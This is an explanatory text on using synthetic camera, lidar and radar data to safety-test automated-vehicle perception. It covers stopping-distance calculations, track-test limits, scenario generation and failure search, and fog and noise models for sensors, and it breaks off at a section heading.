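# Synthetic Data for Safety Testing of Driving Perception

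## Why dangerous cases are tested with synthetic data

Automated vehicles detect people, other vehicles and obstacles with software trained on examples. Developers need to know how that software behaves when a mistake could kill someone, but many such situations are impossible to act out on a road or a test track. For these they use synthetic sensor data, which is camera, lidar or radar data that is at least partly computer-generated rather than recorded. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call simulation essential for testing these vehicles but warn that its differences from reality can undermine the conclusions.

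### From sensor data to a collision

The perception component is the learned part of a driving system that turns sensor data into objects, positions and road structure. Cameras supply images. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the component's outputs by how much they convey. A flat box drawn on the image gives an object's class and rough position. A three-dimensional box adds its distance, size and orientation, while segmentation assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian.

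Planning software then uses this output to choose a path and a speed, and control software carries out the plan by steering and braking. Some newer systems replace part or all of this chain with a single learned mapping from sensor data to driving commands, so a tester may have no list of objects to check and have to judge the driving itself.

A detector usually gives each object a confidence score, and developers set a threshold below which the software discards the object. If a pedestrian scores just under the threshold, the planner gets no information about them. A lower threshold would keep that pedestrian but also let through more shadows and reflections, and a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. Detection can also come too late to be useful.

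Lateness is the easiest of these errors to quantify. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a child steps out 20 m ahead, at dusk, in rain. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs v²/2a, or about 12 m, to stop. It covers the other 8 m in about 0.57 s, and in that time the perception component has to detect the child, the planner has to order an emergency stop and the brakes have to respond. The table gives the speed at which the car reaches the child if full braking starts later than that. The speeds are calculated for a child who stays in the car's path and brakes that reach full force instantly.

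| Full braking starts after | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|
| 0.57 s | 0 km/h |
| 0.6 s | 9 km/h |
| 0.7 s | 19 km/h |
| 0.8 s | 26 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 35 km/h |
| never | 50 km/h |

A camera that takes 20 frames a second captures about eleven in 0.57 s. If the brakes take an assumed 0.2 s to respond, seven frames remain, which leaves little margin for a system that needs three agreeing frames before it trusts a detection. A deceleration of 8 m/s² is also high for a wet road. At 6 m/s², the car needs 16 m to stop, which leaves only 0.28 s for everything else.

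### What a track can stage

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, routinely tests part of this example with a child dummy that comes out from behind parked cars. In its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, by day and at night, and the dummy moves at 5 km/h towards one of three points on the car's front. The manufacturer predicts the result for each combination of speed and impact point, and a laboratory then checks a random sample, normally five by day and five at night. Specialist companies make the test equipment. *Euro NCAP approves AB Dynamics child pedestrian ADAS test target* (Youd, 2026) reports the approval of a new child dummy that joins a range of adult, bicycle, motorcycle and vehicle targets.

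The track tests don't reproduce the dusk or the rain, though. Euro NCAP requires a dry track, no falling rain, visibility of more than 1 km and, for daylight tests, more than 2,000 lux without strong shadows. Laboratories may not drive towards or away from direct sun. These rules make results comparable between laboratories, but they also remove much of what makes the child hard to detect. For rain, fog, dirt and sun glare, Euro NCAP prescribes no track test and relies on manufacturers' data from real driving.

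Weather chambers supply some of the missing data. Cerema, a French public agency, runs one at Clermont-Ferrand where it controls the intensity of rain and the visibility and drop size of fog, by day or at night. PRISSMA, a French research project, lists others in Germany, Japan and South Korea. The French chamber is a covered track about 30 m long. A car at 50 km/h would cross it in 2.2 s, so there is no room to reach that speed, encounter a child and stop.

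A chamber of that size is better suited to testing sensors than emergency stops. Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, recorded 100 real pedestrians there, some carrying umbrellas, large boxes or a snowboard. Real people could take part because the test needed cameras but no oncoming car. The researchers ran YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on the images and scored it from 0 to 1, where a high score means it found most pedestrians with few false detections. It scored 0.90 in clear air, 0.85 in fog with 23 m of visibility and 0.27 in fog with 10 m.

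Their experiment also casts doubt on the use of a single certified dummy in standard tests. They estimated that a score based on one or two pedestrians has an uncertainty of around 30%, and that using about 15 different people reduces it to below 10%. Physical tests therefore also have a realism problem, and passing one is weaker evidence about children in general than it may seem.

### What nobody can stage

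Testing a moving car with a real child in its path is too dangerous, because a test is only worth running if the car might fail it.

Danger also limits tests with oncoming traffic. Euro NCAP's head-on cases run up to 100 km/h for each car, a closing speed of 200 km/h. Laboratories do not routinely run any of them, because the moving platforms under the soft targets have limits and a failed run could injure staff or damage the car or equipment. Sending a real car with a driver the wrong way down a motorway would be too dangerous. A manufacturer that claims good performance in the head-on cases submits simulation results or data from its own track, and Euro NCAP keeps the right to run a physical check.

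Soft targets can stand in for a few cars, but staging a twenty-vehicle pile-up would be expensive, and the vehicles would skid, spin and hit one another differently on each run. Tornadoes cannot be staged, and they are too rare for a test team to wait for one to cross a road. Waymo, which operates robotaxis, can generate such scenes with its World Model, a learned generator of sensor data.

Real-world tests in rare light and weather can take years because there are so many combinations to cover. Suppose a developer wants to run the child example at four rain intensities, five light levels, ten sets of clothing and five starting positions, and to repeat each combination ten times, for a total of 10,000 runs. If half an hour of usable dusk allows three runs, the programme would take more than nine years of consecutive rainy evenings, and the light would change between the first run and the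 third each evening. In a simulator, the same 10,000 runs are limited only by computing time, and the developer can hold the rain constant while changing only the coat.

### Why not simply drive until the cases turn up?

A developer could instead put cars on the road and wait. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how long that would take. Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, and treat the miles as independent. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than F, a developer needs

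C = 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

For a tiny F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and for C = 95% the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), about −3.0. So n is roughly 3/F. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the benchmark that Kalra and Paddock chose, and 3 divided by that rate comes to about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. (With the American rate for 2024, about 1.20, the answer falls to 250 million miles.)

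This calculation gives the lowest mileage because it assumes that nobody dies. One death during testing raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, takes about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far.

The argument concerns deaths and is weaker for injuries. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires only about 4 million failure-free miles. Commercial fleets are also far larger now than the 55 cars Google was testing when the report appeared, so they can drive the required miles in fewer years. But a fleet large enough to do this quickly is already in public service, and its passengers and the people around it bear the risk the test was meant to measure. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that a software change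 can require new evidence, and developers change software constantly.

An overall death rate is also a poor measure of how well a car handles any particular danger. Suppose that a child steps out in rain at dusk once every 10 million miles, a figure invented for illustration. 275 million miles would include about 27 of these encounters. Even if the car stopped every time, we could rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in ten. Getting so little evidence from so many miles is probably the best reason to create the encounter deliberately and repeat it thousands of times.

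### Fixed recordings and live reactions

Developers use synthetic data for both training and testing, but realism matters more in testing. Crude or even absurd training images can be useful if they improve the component's performance on real ones. A test measures the component without changing it, so an unrealistic detail, such as a badly rendered raindrop, can directly distort the result. If developers use the same generator for both, the component may learn the generator's quirks in training and then perform better on the test than on the road.

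Tests come in two designs. An open-loop test runs the component on fixed sensor data, which the component's output does not affect. In the child example, the data could be two seconds of video, and the tester notes the frame in which the child first appears in the output. This kind of test is repeatable and needs few resources, and it is good for checking the narrow question of whether detection came early enough to leave time to brake.

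In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what its sensors receive next. If the car brakes for a child, the child grows more slowly in the image and the nose of the car dips, which tilts the camera. If the detector then loses the child for three frames, the planner may release the brakes, leaving the car closer to the child and moving faster than if it had kept braking. An open-loop test records those three frames only as a small loss of accuracy. Studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues cite found that the two kinds of test can identify different inputs as causes of failure, so a good open-loop score is not enough to predict how the car will behave.

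Closed-loop tests also need views that recordings can't provide. A recording shows the street only from where the recording car went, so if the tested car brakes or swerves differently, the views from its new positions have to be computed. One option is a vehicle-in-the-loop test, in which a real car drives on an empty track and reacts to a virtual child. This tests the car with its real tyres and brakes without putting anyone in danger, but the image of the child is still synthetic.

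### Two ways to be misled

A synthetic test can miss real failures or produce failures that would not occur in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the first error false confidence, which arises when a simulator is more benign than reality. For example, if the simulated rain is too thin, the detector might pick out the child after 0.2 s and the car would stop in time, while on a real street detection would take 0.6 s and the car would not stop in time. The second error is a false alarm. A rendered coat with a flickering outline, for instance, might confuse the detector in a way that no real coat would.

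Segonne and Duthon found that their detector did worse in computed fog than in fog made in a chamber. They added computed fog to their clear-weather images and compared the result with chamber fog at about 23 m of visibility. On a stricter version of their score, the detector reached 0.50 in the computed fog, which also looked thicker, and 0.56 in the chamber fog. A developer who relied on the computed fog would have somewhat underestimated the detector. Chamber fog is artificial too, so the comparison doesn't show how either compares with fog on a real road.

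False confidence is more dangerous than a false alarm because it can pass unnoticed into the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and an unsafe system can then reach the road. An engineer who investigates a false alarm at least has a chance of finding the flickering coat that caused it. But false alarms can do more harm than wasting hours. An engineer who believes the failure is real may lower the detection threshold to fix it, and production cars will then brake for shadows.

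## Choosing which dangerous cases to generate

To simulate a hazard such as "a child steps out from behind a parked van at dusk, in rain", a test team has to set values for how far away the car is at that moment, how fast the child walks, what the child is wearing and how hard the rain is falling. There are far more combinations of these values than the team could ever run, so it has to choose which ones to test.

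### From a description to one test

The team begins by listing what can vary and giving each item a range. The ranges should come from the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. One value from each range makes a concrete scenario that the simulator can run. For the child, with invented numbers, the steps look like this:

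| In words | Range | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| A car approaches | 30 to 60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| A child steps out ahead of it | 10 to 30 m away | 20 m |
| The child walks or runs | 1.0 to 2.5 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Dusk | Sun from 6° below to 2° above the horizon | 2° below |
| Rain | 2 to 20 mm/h | 8 mm/h |
| Ordinary clothes | Five coats, from black to reflective yellow | Black |

Scenic is a programming language for writing down such families of scenarios. Fremont and Yue (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced it for the design and analysis of perception systems. A Scenic program fixes some features of a scene and leaves others random. A program for heavy traffic, to take an example from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), might specify how the gaps between cars are distributed and let the location be any three-lane road in a city. A shortened program for the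 child could read:

```
param weather = Uniform('SoftRainSunset', 'HardRainSunset')
STEP_OUT_DISTANCE = Range(10, 30)    # metres from car to child
WALKING_SPEED = Range(1.0, 2.5)      # metres per second

behavior StepOut():
    while (distance from self to ego) > STEP_OUT_DISTANCE:
        wait
    take SetWalkingDirectionAction(self.heading), SetWalkingSpeedAction(WALKING_SPEED)

ego = Car on ego_lane.centerline,
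    with behavior FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=13.9)
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
van = Car left of spot by 0.5
child = Pedestrian ahead of van by Range(0.3, 1.5),
    facing 90 deg relative to roadDirection,
    with behavior StepOut()

require (distance from ego to child) > 40
```

Here "ego" is the car under test. The child waits in front of the van until the car comes within the chosen distance, then walks into the road. *A Customizable Dynamic Scenario Modeling and Data Generation Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses the same kind of distance trigger for a badly parked car that pulls out. The last line is a hard constraint, so Scenic discards any sampled scene in which the car starts too close. A soft constraint only has to hold with a stated probability.

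Programs like this have a regular structure, so they can be generated automatically. *ScenicRules* (2026) generates them from a short list of manoeuvres and positions, filling in the map, the parameters and their ranges, the starting positions, the behaviours and finally the road users. The main industry format, ASAM OpenSCENARIO, describes similar scenarios using triggers and actions that different simulators can read.

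Each run of the program draws a new concrete scenario, and many of these are harmless even when the range for each parameter is sensible. Suppose the child has to walk 1.5 m to enter the car's path. At 1.0 m/s this takes 1.5 s, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 21 m. If the child sets off when the car is 15 m away, the car will have gone past before the child reaches its path.

### Where the cases come from

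Crash reports are an obvious source of dangerous cases because the crashes really happened. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started with 2,295 crash records from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Removing those with a redacted narrative left 1,911. They then kept only crashes in which both parties were going straight or turning, since their simulator could easily reproduce those movements, which left 235. Of these, 214 happened at intersections and one in a traffic circle.

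The second cut removed almost nine in ten of the readable reports for reasons unrelated to danger. It excluded reversing, for example, because reversing was awkward to simulate. Crash reports are also a poor guide for choosing perception tests, because they record who turned and who went straight but rarely what the camera captured in the second before impact.

Fleet logs contain the missing sensor data. Engineers can search them for hard braking, safety driver takeovers, or disagreement between camera and lidar. But these searches can easily overlook failures that didn't affect how the car drove. If the detector missed a child who stayed on the pavement, the car drove on normally and nothing flags the clip. Running a slower, more accurate detector over the same recording afterwards should catch some of these misses.

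Experts can also identify hazards before anything goes wrong. They take each output of the perception component, ask how it could be wrong (missing, late, at the wrong distance, in the wrong class) and look for situations where that error would hurt someone. The scenario templates that Euro NCAP and NHTSA use come from experts who studied past failures. Parashar and Fan object that such templates are rigid. The template for a car braking ahead varies the two cars' speeds but leaves out roadworks, which they say make failure much more likely.

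For perception, the most useful source is probably a list of conditions that disturb each sensor. Low sun can overexpose a camera image, and fog hides distant objects from the camera. Raindrops shorten a lidar's range, add noise to its distance measurements and produce false points where the beam bounces off a drop. Radar can pick up ghost objects from reflections off metal barriers. In the safety standard ISO 21448, a circumstance that sets off hazardous behaviour without any part being broken is called a triggering condition. In the child example, a team would check whether each condition on the list could delay detection of the child by a few tenths of a second.

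### How many combinations are enough?

Suppose a team varies eight factors, such as rain, light, and the pedestrian's coat and walking speed, with five values for each. That gives 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At a minute per simulation, one machine would need about 271 days to run them all. A large company could spread the work over many machines, but a ninth factor with five values would multiply the total by five.

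Pairwise testing asks for much less. It requires only that every pair of values from two different factors occur together in at least one test. Eight factors form 28 pairs of factors, and each of those has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, for a total of 700. One test covers 28 of them, so a plan needs at least 700/28 = 25 tests. (The real minimum is somewhat higher, because a perfect 25-test plan can hold no more than six factors of five values.)

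This approach needs far fewer tests because it ignores failures that require three conditions at once. There are 56 ways to choose three factors and 125 combinations of values for each, which makes 7,000 triples. A plan of 33 tests, a realistic size for this problem, can cover at most 33 × 56 = 1,848 of them, or 26%. If the detector misses the child only when the coat is black, the light is lowest and the rain is heaviest, the plan will probably not reveal the failure. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests, which is still a small number for a simulator.

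Testing every point on the grid still leaves gaps between the five values. If glare hides the child only when the sun is within a degree of a particular angle, a grid with 5° steps can miss it. The grid also covers only the factors that somebody thought to include.

### Searching for failures

A coverage plan fixes all its tests in advance. A search uses the result of each test to choose the next one. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the problem as follows. Let x stand for the disturbances in one run, such as the rain, the light and the moment when the child moves. The simulator turns x into a sequence of events f(x), and a safety property ψ states what must hold throughout, for instance that the car never touches the child. The simplest goal, called falsification, is to find any x for which f(x)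 violates ψ. A more demanding goal is to find the likeliest failure:

maximise p(x), subject to f(x) violating ψ,

where p(x) is a model of how probable the disturbances are in real life. Estimating the overall failure rate is a separate task, for which testers often use importance sampling.

Most searches also need a score that falls as a run gets closer to failure. For collisions, a common choice is the miss distance, the smallest gap between the car and the other party. A perception test could instead use the time left before braking must start when the detector reports the child. If full braking has to start within 0.57 s, as in the emergency stop at 50 km/h, detection after 0.1 s and after 0.5 s would both pass a pass-or-fail check, but their scores would be 0.47 s and 0.07 s.

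**Random sampling** draws values, runs the test and checks ψ, with no objective to guide the search. It needs no knowledge of the system under test (the exact version of the component or vehicle on trial). But if failures occupy a thousandth of the space, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one region of failures is a hundred times larger than another, nearly all the failures found will be duplicates from the larger region.

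**Bayesian optimisation** tries to find the lowest score in as few runs as possible. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict a score, with an uncertainty, for each untried scenario. It then runs a scenario with a low predicted score or a large uncertainty, and updates the model with the result. The method needs only inputs and scores, so it suits slow simulators with a modest number of parameters, but it can keep finding one kind of failure and miss others.

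*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) shows that the choice of score affects how quickly and reliably a search finds failures. The experiment varied six parameters, including the car's starting offset from the centre line, a crosswind of up to 25 m/s and road friction from ice to dry asphalt. A baseline grid of 19,800 simulations revealed clusters of failures of different sizes. One search took 472 simulations, far more than the others, which suggests that a single score can be unreliable for finding every type of failure. With a cruder score, which recorded only whether a numerical solver had failed, the search explored more widely and found the smaller cluster in fewer simulations on average, with less variation between runs.

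**Evolutionary search** also minimises a score, but it works on a population of scenarios. It runs them all, drops the safest, and replaces those by combining or slightly changing the rest. It too needs no access to the system's internals, and it handles categories such as coat colour as easily as distances. However, it needs many runs, and the population may end up as near-copies of one failure. Combining two valid scenarios can also produce an impossible one, in which the child and the van occupy the same space.

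Some methods reduce these problems. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) looks for near misses in runs that ended safely, then makes small random changes to the simulation around those moments, which turned many of the near misses into failures. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, a Stanford thesis, uses genetic programming to evolve descriptions of failures, so an engineer can read one description instead of looking through 300 duplicates. For example, a description might be that the detector fails whenever the rain stays above some level until the child has left the van's shadow.

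**Gradient-based attack** needs the most knowledge, because it uses the detector's internal weights. The aim is to lower the detector's confidence s in an object by as much as possible while keeping the change to the image small. Calculus gives the effect of each pixel on s, and the attack repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that lowers it. To change something physical, such as the pattern θ on a coat, the calculation has to run back through the renderer that produced the image I:

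∂s/∂θ = (∂s/∂I) · (∂I/∂θ).

This requires a differentiable renderer, for which the second factor can be computed. *ALLUDE* (2026) provides an environment for such tests, with presets for 10 objects, 10 scenes, 5 camera trajectories, 9 weather conditions and 3 detectors. An attack that works at noon can be retried at dusk or in heavy fog. The resulting pattern may fool only the detector used to produce it. It may also be one that no real coat has, which makes these attacks better evidence about sabotage than about ordinary traffic.

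**Adaptive stress testing** looks for the most likely failure. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that improves by trial and reward, chooses a disturbance at each time step. It receives a reward of log p(a) for a disturbance of probability p(a), no further reward once the system fails, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so if the disturbances are independent, the most probable sequence that causes a failure earns the highest total reward. The agent needs a simulator that it can step and reset, and a believable model of p, but not access to the detector's internals. If the model of p is wrong, the agent may settle on a failure that isn't the most likely one.

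Adaptive stress testing was first used for aircraft collision avoidance. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars, looking for failures in their decisions. Deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than a tree search, and found them more efficiently. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) then applied the method to perception.

The researchers took 123 clear-weather recordings of 20 s each from the nuScenes driving dataset and added simulated rain to the lidar data. The system under test detected vehicles, tracked them from frame to frame and predicted their paths. The researchers counted a position error above 2 m or a lost track as a tracking failure. For comparison, they also ran a random search and an attack that uses the detector's internal features to find and delete the lidar points most important for detection.

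| Method | Disturbance | Scenes with a failure found | Average time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Rain, 5–15 mm/h | 22% | 60 min |
| Random search | Rain, 20–40 mm/h | 25% | 60 min |
| Adaptive stress testing | Rain, 5–15 mm/h | 32% | 90 min |
| Adaptive stress testing | Rain, 20–40 mm/h | 51% | 90 min |
| Attack using internals | Deleted points | 69% | 200 min |

The attack had the highest success rate, but it disturbed the vehicles' points far more than the rain did. In a simpler example with one vehicle, stress testing needed to remove only 15 lidar points, all in one frame, to turn the vehicle's detected heading by almost 180°. The attack removed 112 points over several frames. Delecki and colleagues assumed that each point disappears independently with a probability of 10%, so every extra missing point makes a sequence nine times less likely, and the 15-point failure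 is vastly more probable under this assumption. But dirt on the sensor removes neighbouring points together, so losing 112 points might not be so rare under a model that allowed for this.

### Failures that say little about the detector

A search looks for the cases that score best, so a badly chosen score leads it to the wrong ones. The car needs 12 m to stop from 50 km/h, so if the child steps out 10 m ahead, the car will hit the child at about 21 km/h even if it detects them instantly and the brakes respond at once. The range in the table above starts at 10 m, so a search that minimises the miss distance would quickly find these cases and report many collisions that no detector could have prevented.

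An easy check is to rerun the scenario with the ground truth, the correct description of the scene, in place of the perception output. If the car still crashes, the detector didn't cause the crash. A team can also have the search reject any scenario in which even an ideal car could not avoid a crash. The 2019 stress-testing paper lists a tighter definition of the events of interest as future work.

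Impossible behaviour is harder to exclude. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *A survey of safety evaluation data generation techniques for autonomous driving* that reinforcement learning targets a system's weak points well but gives little control over whether the resulting scenes are physically plausible. One remedy, which Corso and colleagues describe, is to penalise simulated drivers for breaking traffic rules. The penalty needs care because real drivers break these rules too, and a search that allowed only law-abiding traffic would never produce a car that runs a red light.

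### Movements and appearance

Most of this research searches over the movements of road users, and much of it doesn't test perception. Parashar and Fan sorted the 235 crashes into 20 clusters and ran one scenario for each. GPT 5.2, a language model, rewrote the crash narratives, turned them into simulator settings and adjusted the settings to narrow the gap between the vehicles. It also replaced crashes that were plainly the other driver's fault with plausible alternatives, so the tests are variations on real crashes, not reconstructions. The 20 scenarios exposed failures, but the car followed a fixed driving rule in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and the experiment tested its steering and braking, not its perception.

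A test that stresses perception has to vary what reaches the sensors. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did this with a virtual car that approached a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) in CARLA, an open-source simulator. They varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's height and direction at three levels each, and combined these with four degrees of obstruction. They ran all 972 combinations (3⁵ × 4), a complete grid rather than a guided search. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather, trees, graffiti and altered signs.

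Five off-the-shelf detectors processed each image. To pass, their average confidence in the sign had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m away, its stopping distance on a dry road, and remain at or above that level. Fog and low sun impaired detection most, but one of the clearest failures occurred in good weather, when a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. Average confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only once the car was within 13.55 m. At night in heavy rain, with the same ambulance, confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. That drop might have caused a planner that had begun braking to release the brakes.

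A pairwise plan would have found the ambulance problem because it pairs each type of obstruction with every level of every weather factor. It could have started with as few as 12 tests. The extra tests in the full grid are useful where three or more conditions combine, such as fog, darkness and an obstruction. However, Vassilev and colleagues describe selected failures and don't state what share of the 972 scenarios failed. Their results are also averaged over five general-purpose detectors rather than taken from an actual car.

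### Did the generator produce what the tester asked for?

In CARLA, a tester who sets fog to 67% gets fog, but generative simulators follow requests less reliably. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night that yields a daytime scene containing only vehicles. If testers count rain, night and pedestrian as covered because they requested them, their coverage figure will be wrong.

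WM-Cov is an accounting method that works with any generator. It compares the conditions requested, the conditions that occurred, and the conditions supported by valid evidence. Suppose a team requests 40 combinations and the generator produces 30, but for 12 of those the only runs are duplicates or artefacts (events caused by a fault in the simulation). Requested-to-realised coverage is then 30/40 = 75%, while valid coverage is 18/40 = 45%.

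An auditor labels every run. Plausible failures, close calls and safe runs all count as evidence, but a repeated failure counts only once when the team measures diversity. Artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a broken edge in the road map, do not count, and neither do runs that missed the requested conditions. The team may stop testing when recent runs add almost no new coverage or types of failure, the uncertainty in the estimated failure rate is small enough, few runs are artefacts, and every required condition has been tested.

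Cui and colleagues first applied the method to 1,219 dangerous-looking events from TeraSim, a generator of traffic situations. They counted 230 valid failures, 299 other valid critical events and 690 artefacts. More than half of the apparent danger was therefore worthless as evidence. They then compared rules for choosing 100 of these events:

| Rule for choosing 100 events | Valid failures | Artefacts | Coverage (0 to 1) |
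|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 55 | 0.24 |
| Highest risk | 100 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Widest coverage | 17 | 58 | 0.24 |
| WM-Cov | 99 | 0 | 0.23 |

WM-Cov kept nearly all the coverage and removed the artefacts. This result is less impressive because the selection rule penalises artefact risk, and the same labelling scheme is then used to identify artefacts. Exact agreement on the labels was also only 41% in an audit of 141 cases, mostly because of disputes over what counts as a duplicate, although artefacts were identified consistently.

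The second experiment used DriveArena, a closed-loop simulator in which a learned image generator supplies the camera views. The researchers made 360 requests, covering two driving systems, runs of 5 and 7.5 s, and six descriptions such as "night rain occlusion". Of these, 304 runs finished and 56 were only partly completed. Among the shorter runs, 174 of 180 finished, compared with 130 of the 180 longer ones. In one group of 15 longer runs, the driving system never responded, and a careless count could have included these as safety tests. Another 80 requests on other routes produced 74 complete runs.

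The 84% completion rate counts runs that finished, but Cui and colleagues did not independently check whether the images matched the requested conditions. The 304 completed runs could therefore include a "night rain" image of a dry, bright street. Anyone using such a generator to test a detector would have to measure the rain and darkness in the images, or have people inspect a sample, before counting the condition as covered.

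## Computing sensor data from physical models

A physics-based simulator starts from the shape, material, position and movement of every object in a scene, plus the light and the weather. It then calculates what reaches each sensor and what the sensor would record. A tester who sets rain and darkness therefore gets a scene with both, but the sensor data can still be wrong if the calculation leaves out a step.

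CARLA, the simulator in the stop-sign experiment, dates from 2017 and runs on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. It comes with towns, vehicles, pedestrians and background traffic, and testers can attach virtual cameras, lidars and radars to a car. In its synchronous mode, all the sensors record the same simulated instant. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) lists CarMaker, VTD and DYNA4 as other established simulators. All four can run in real time and connect to driving software, so they suit closed-loop tests.

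### Cameras

The renderer first calculates how much light arrives at the camera from each direction. Rasterisation, the usual method in video games, projects each surface onto the image and shades it with quick approximations of shadows and reflections. Path tracing follows many random light paths between lamps, surfaces and the camera. It can reproduce, without a special rule, headlamp light that bounces off a wet road onto a child's coat, but it takes much longer than rasterisation.

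*Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a dataset of 105,500 synthetic traffic-sign images, offers every image in both versions. It then imitates the camera by spreading each point of light into a small blob, as a particular 35 mm lens would, and by adding flares around bright lamps, noise that depends on the lighting, and the digital sharpening that many cameras apply.

Lens blur also varies across an image. In *SOLAS*, Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025) traced rays through a two-element lens, applied the resulting blur to two simulated fisheye images, and found that the loss of sharpness differed between the centre and the edge. They did not run a detector, so the effect on detection is unknown, but a simulator with a perfect lens probably makes a child near the edge of the image too easy to detect.

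The image sensor collects light during the exposure and turns it into electric charge. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N electrons has a random error of about √N. This error is 1% for a bright pixel with 10,000 electrons and 10% for a pixel with 100 electrons, such as one showing a black coat at dusk. The electronics also add read noise. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. Each pixel can hold only a limited charge, called its full-well capacity, and appears white beyond that limit.

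*VisionSIM* (2026) renders clean frames at a high rate and then computes the noise, exposure and motion blur for a chosen sensor. A tester can therefore replay the child's approach with a longer exposure or a noisier sensor without rendering the scene again.

Finally, the camera's software reconstructs colour, adjusts brightness, removes noise and sharpens edges. These steps matter because the detector receives the processed image. On a camera 1,280 pixels wide with a 100° view, a child 1.2 m tall and 20 m away is only about 32 pixels high, and strong noise removal can erase much of the outline of a dark coat.

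### The lidar equation

If a lidar's echo returns after a time Δt, the object is cΔt/2 away, where c is the speed of light. Whether there is an echo to measure depends on the returned power. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, start from a model whose peak power for a solid surface is

P = C · P₀ · β₀ · exp(−2αR) / R².

P₀ is the peak power of the pulse, β₀ describes how strongly the surface reflects, R is the distance to the surface, and C covers fixed properties of the sensor. The attenuation α describes how quickly the air absorbs and scatters the beam, and the factor of 2 accounts for the light travelling to the surface and back. The equation assumes that the air is uniform along the beam and that the surface is wider than the beam. A thin pole catches only part of the beam, so its echo fades faster with distance.

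In fog, α can be estimated from visibility. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5%, so exp(−αV) = 0.05 and α = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. At a visibility of 50 m, α is about 0.06 per metre, and the echo from a target 30 m away has exp(−2 × 0.06 × 30) = exp(−3.6) ≈ 2.7% of its clear-air power. This approximation assumes that the fog is uniform and that it weakens the infrared laser as much as it weakens visible light.

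The table gives the same calculation for other distances and for two thinner fogs.

| Visibility | α (per metre) | Power left at 20 m | At 30 m | At 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.018 | 49% | 34% | 12% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 30% | 17% | 2.7% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 9% | 2.7% | 0.07% |

A simulator then has to determine which echoes are too weak for the sensor to detect. *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) describes estimating the minimum detectable power from the sensor's maximum range. Suppose a lidar can just detect a dark coat 100 m away in clear air. In the densest fog in the table, the echo falls to the same minimum power at about 24 m. A lidar that could just detect the coat at 200 m in clear air could detect it up to about 31 m away in that fog, so doubling the clear-air range adds only about 7 m to the range in fog.

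Fog also reflects some light straight back to the sensor. If this echo is stronger than the one from the child, the lidar records a point in mid-air, closer than the child. Hahner and colleagues take each point from a real clear-weather scan, weaken its echo, and calculate the strongest echo from the fog along the same beam. If the fog's echo is stronger, they move the point closer to the sensor. In one of their examples, the fog hides a solid object 30 m away. Their model also explains why false points in real scans appear mostly where a beam points into open space, with no nearby object to return a stronger echo than the fog.

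Part of this balance depends on β₀, which Hahner and colleagues set by hand. They used one value for every surface and adjusted it until the brightness of the points resembled real foggy scans. They also made the strength of the fog's echo depend only on visibility. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) criticizes that fixed relationship because scattering depends on droplet size.

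Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors with the simulated fog and tested them on real dense fog. Compared with training on clear weather alone, average precision at the middle of three difficulty levels rose by 1 to 5 percentage points for cars, but fell for pedestrians with two of the five detectors. These results suggest only that the simulated fog has some realistic features.

### Which lidar details change the result?

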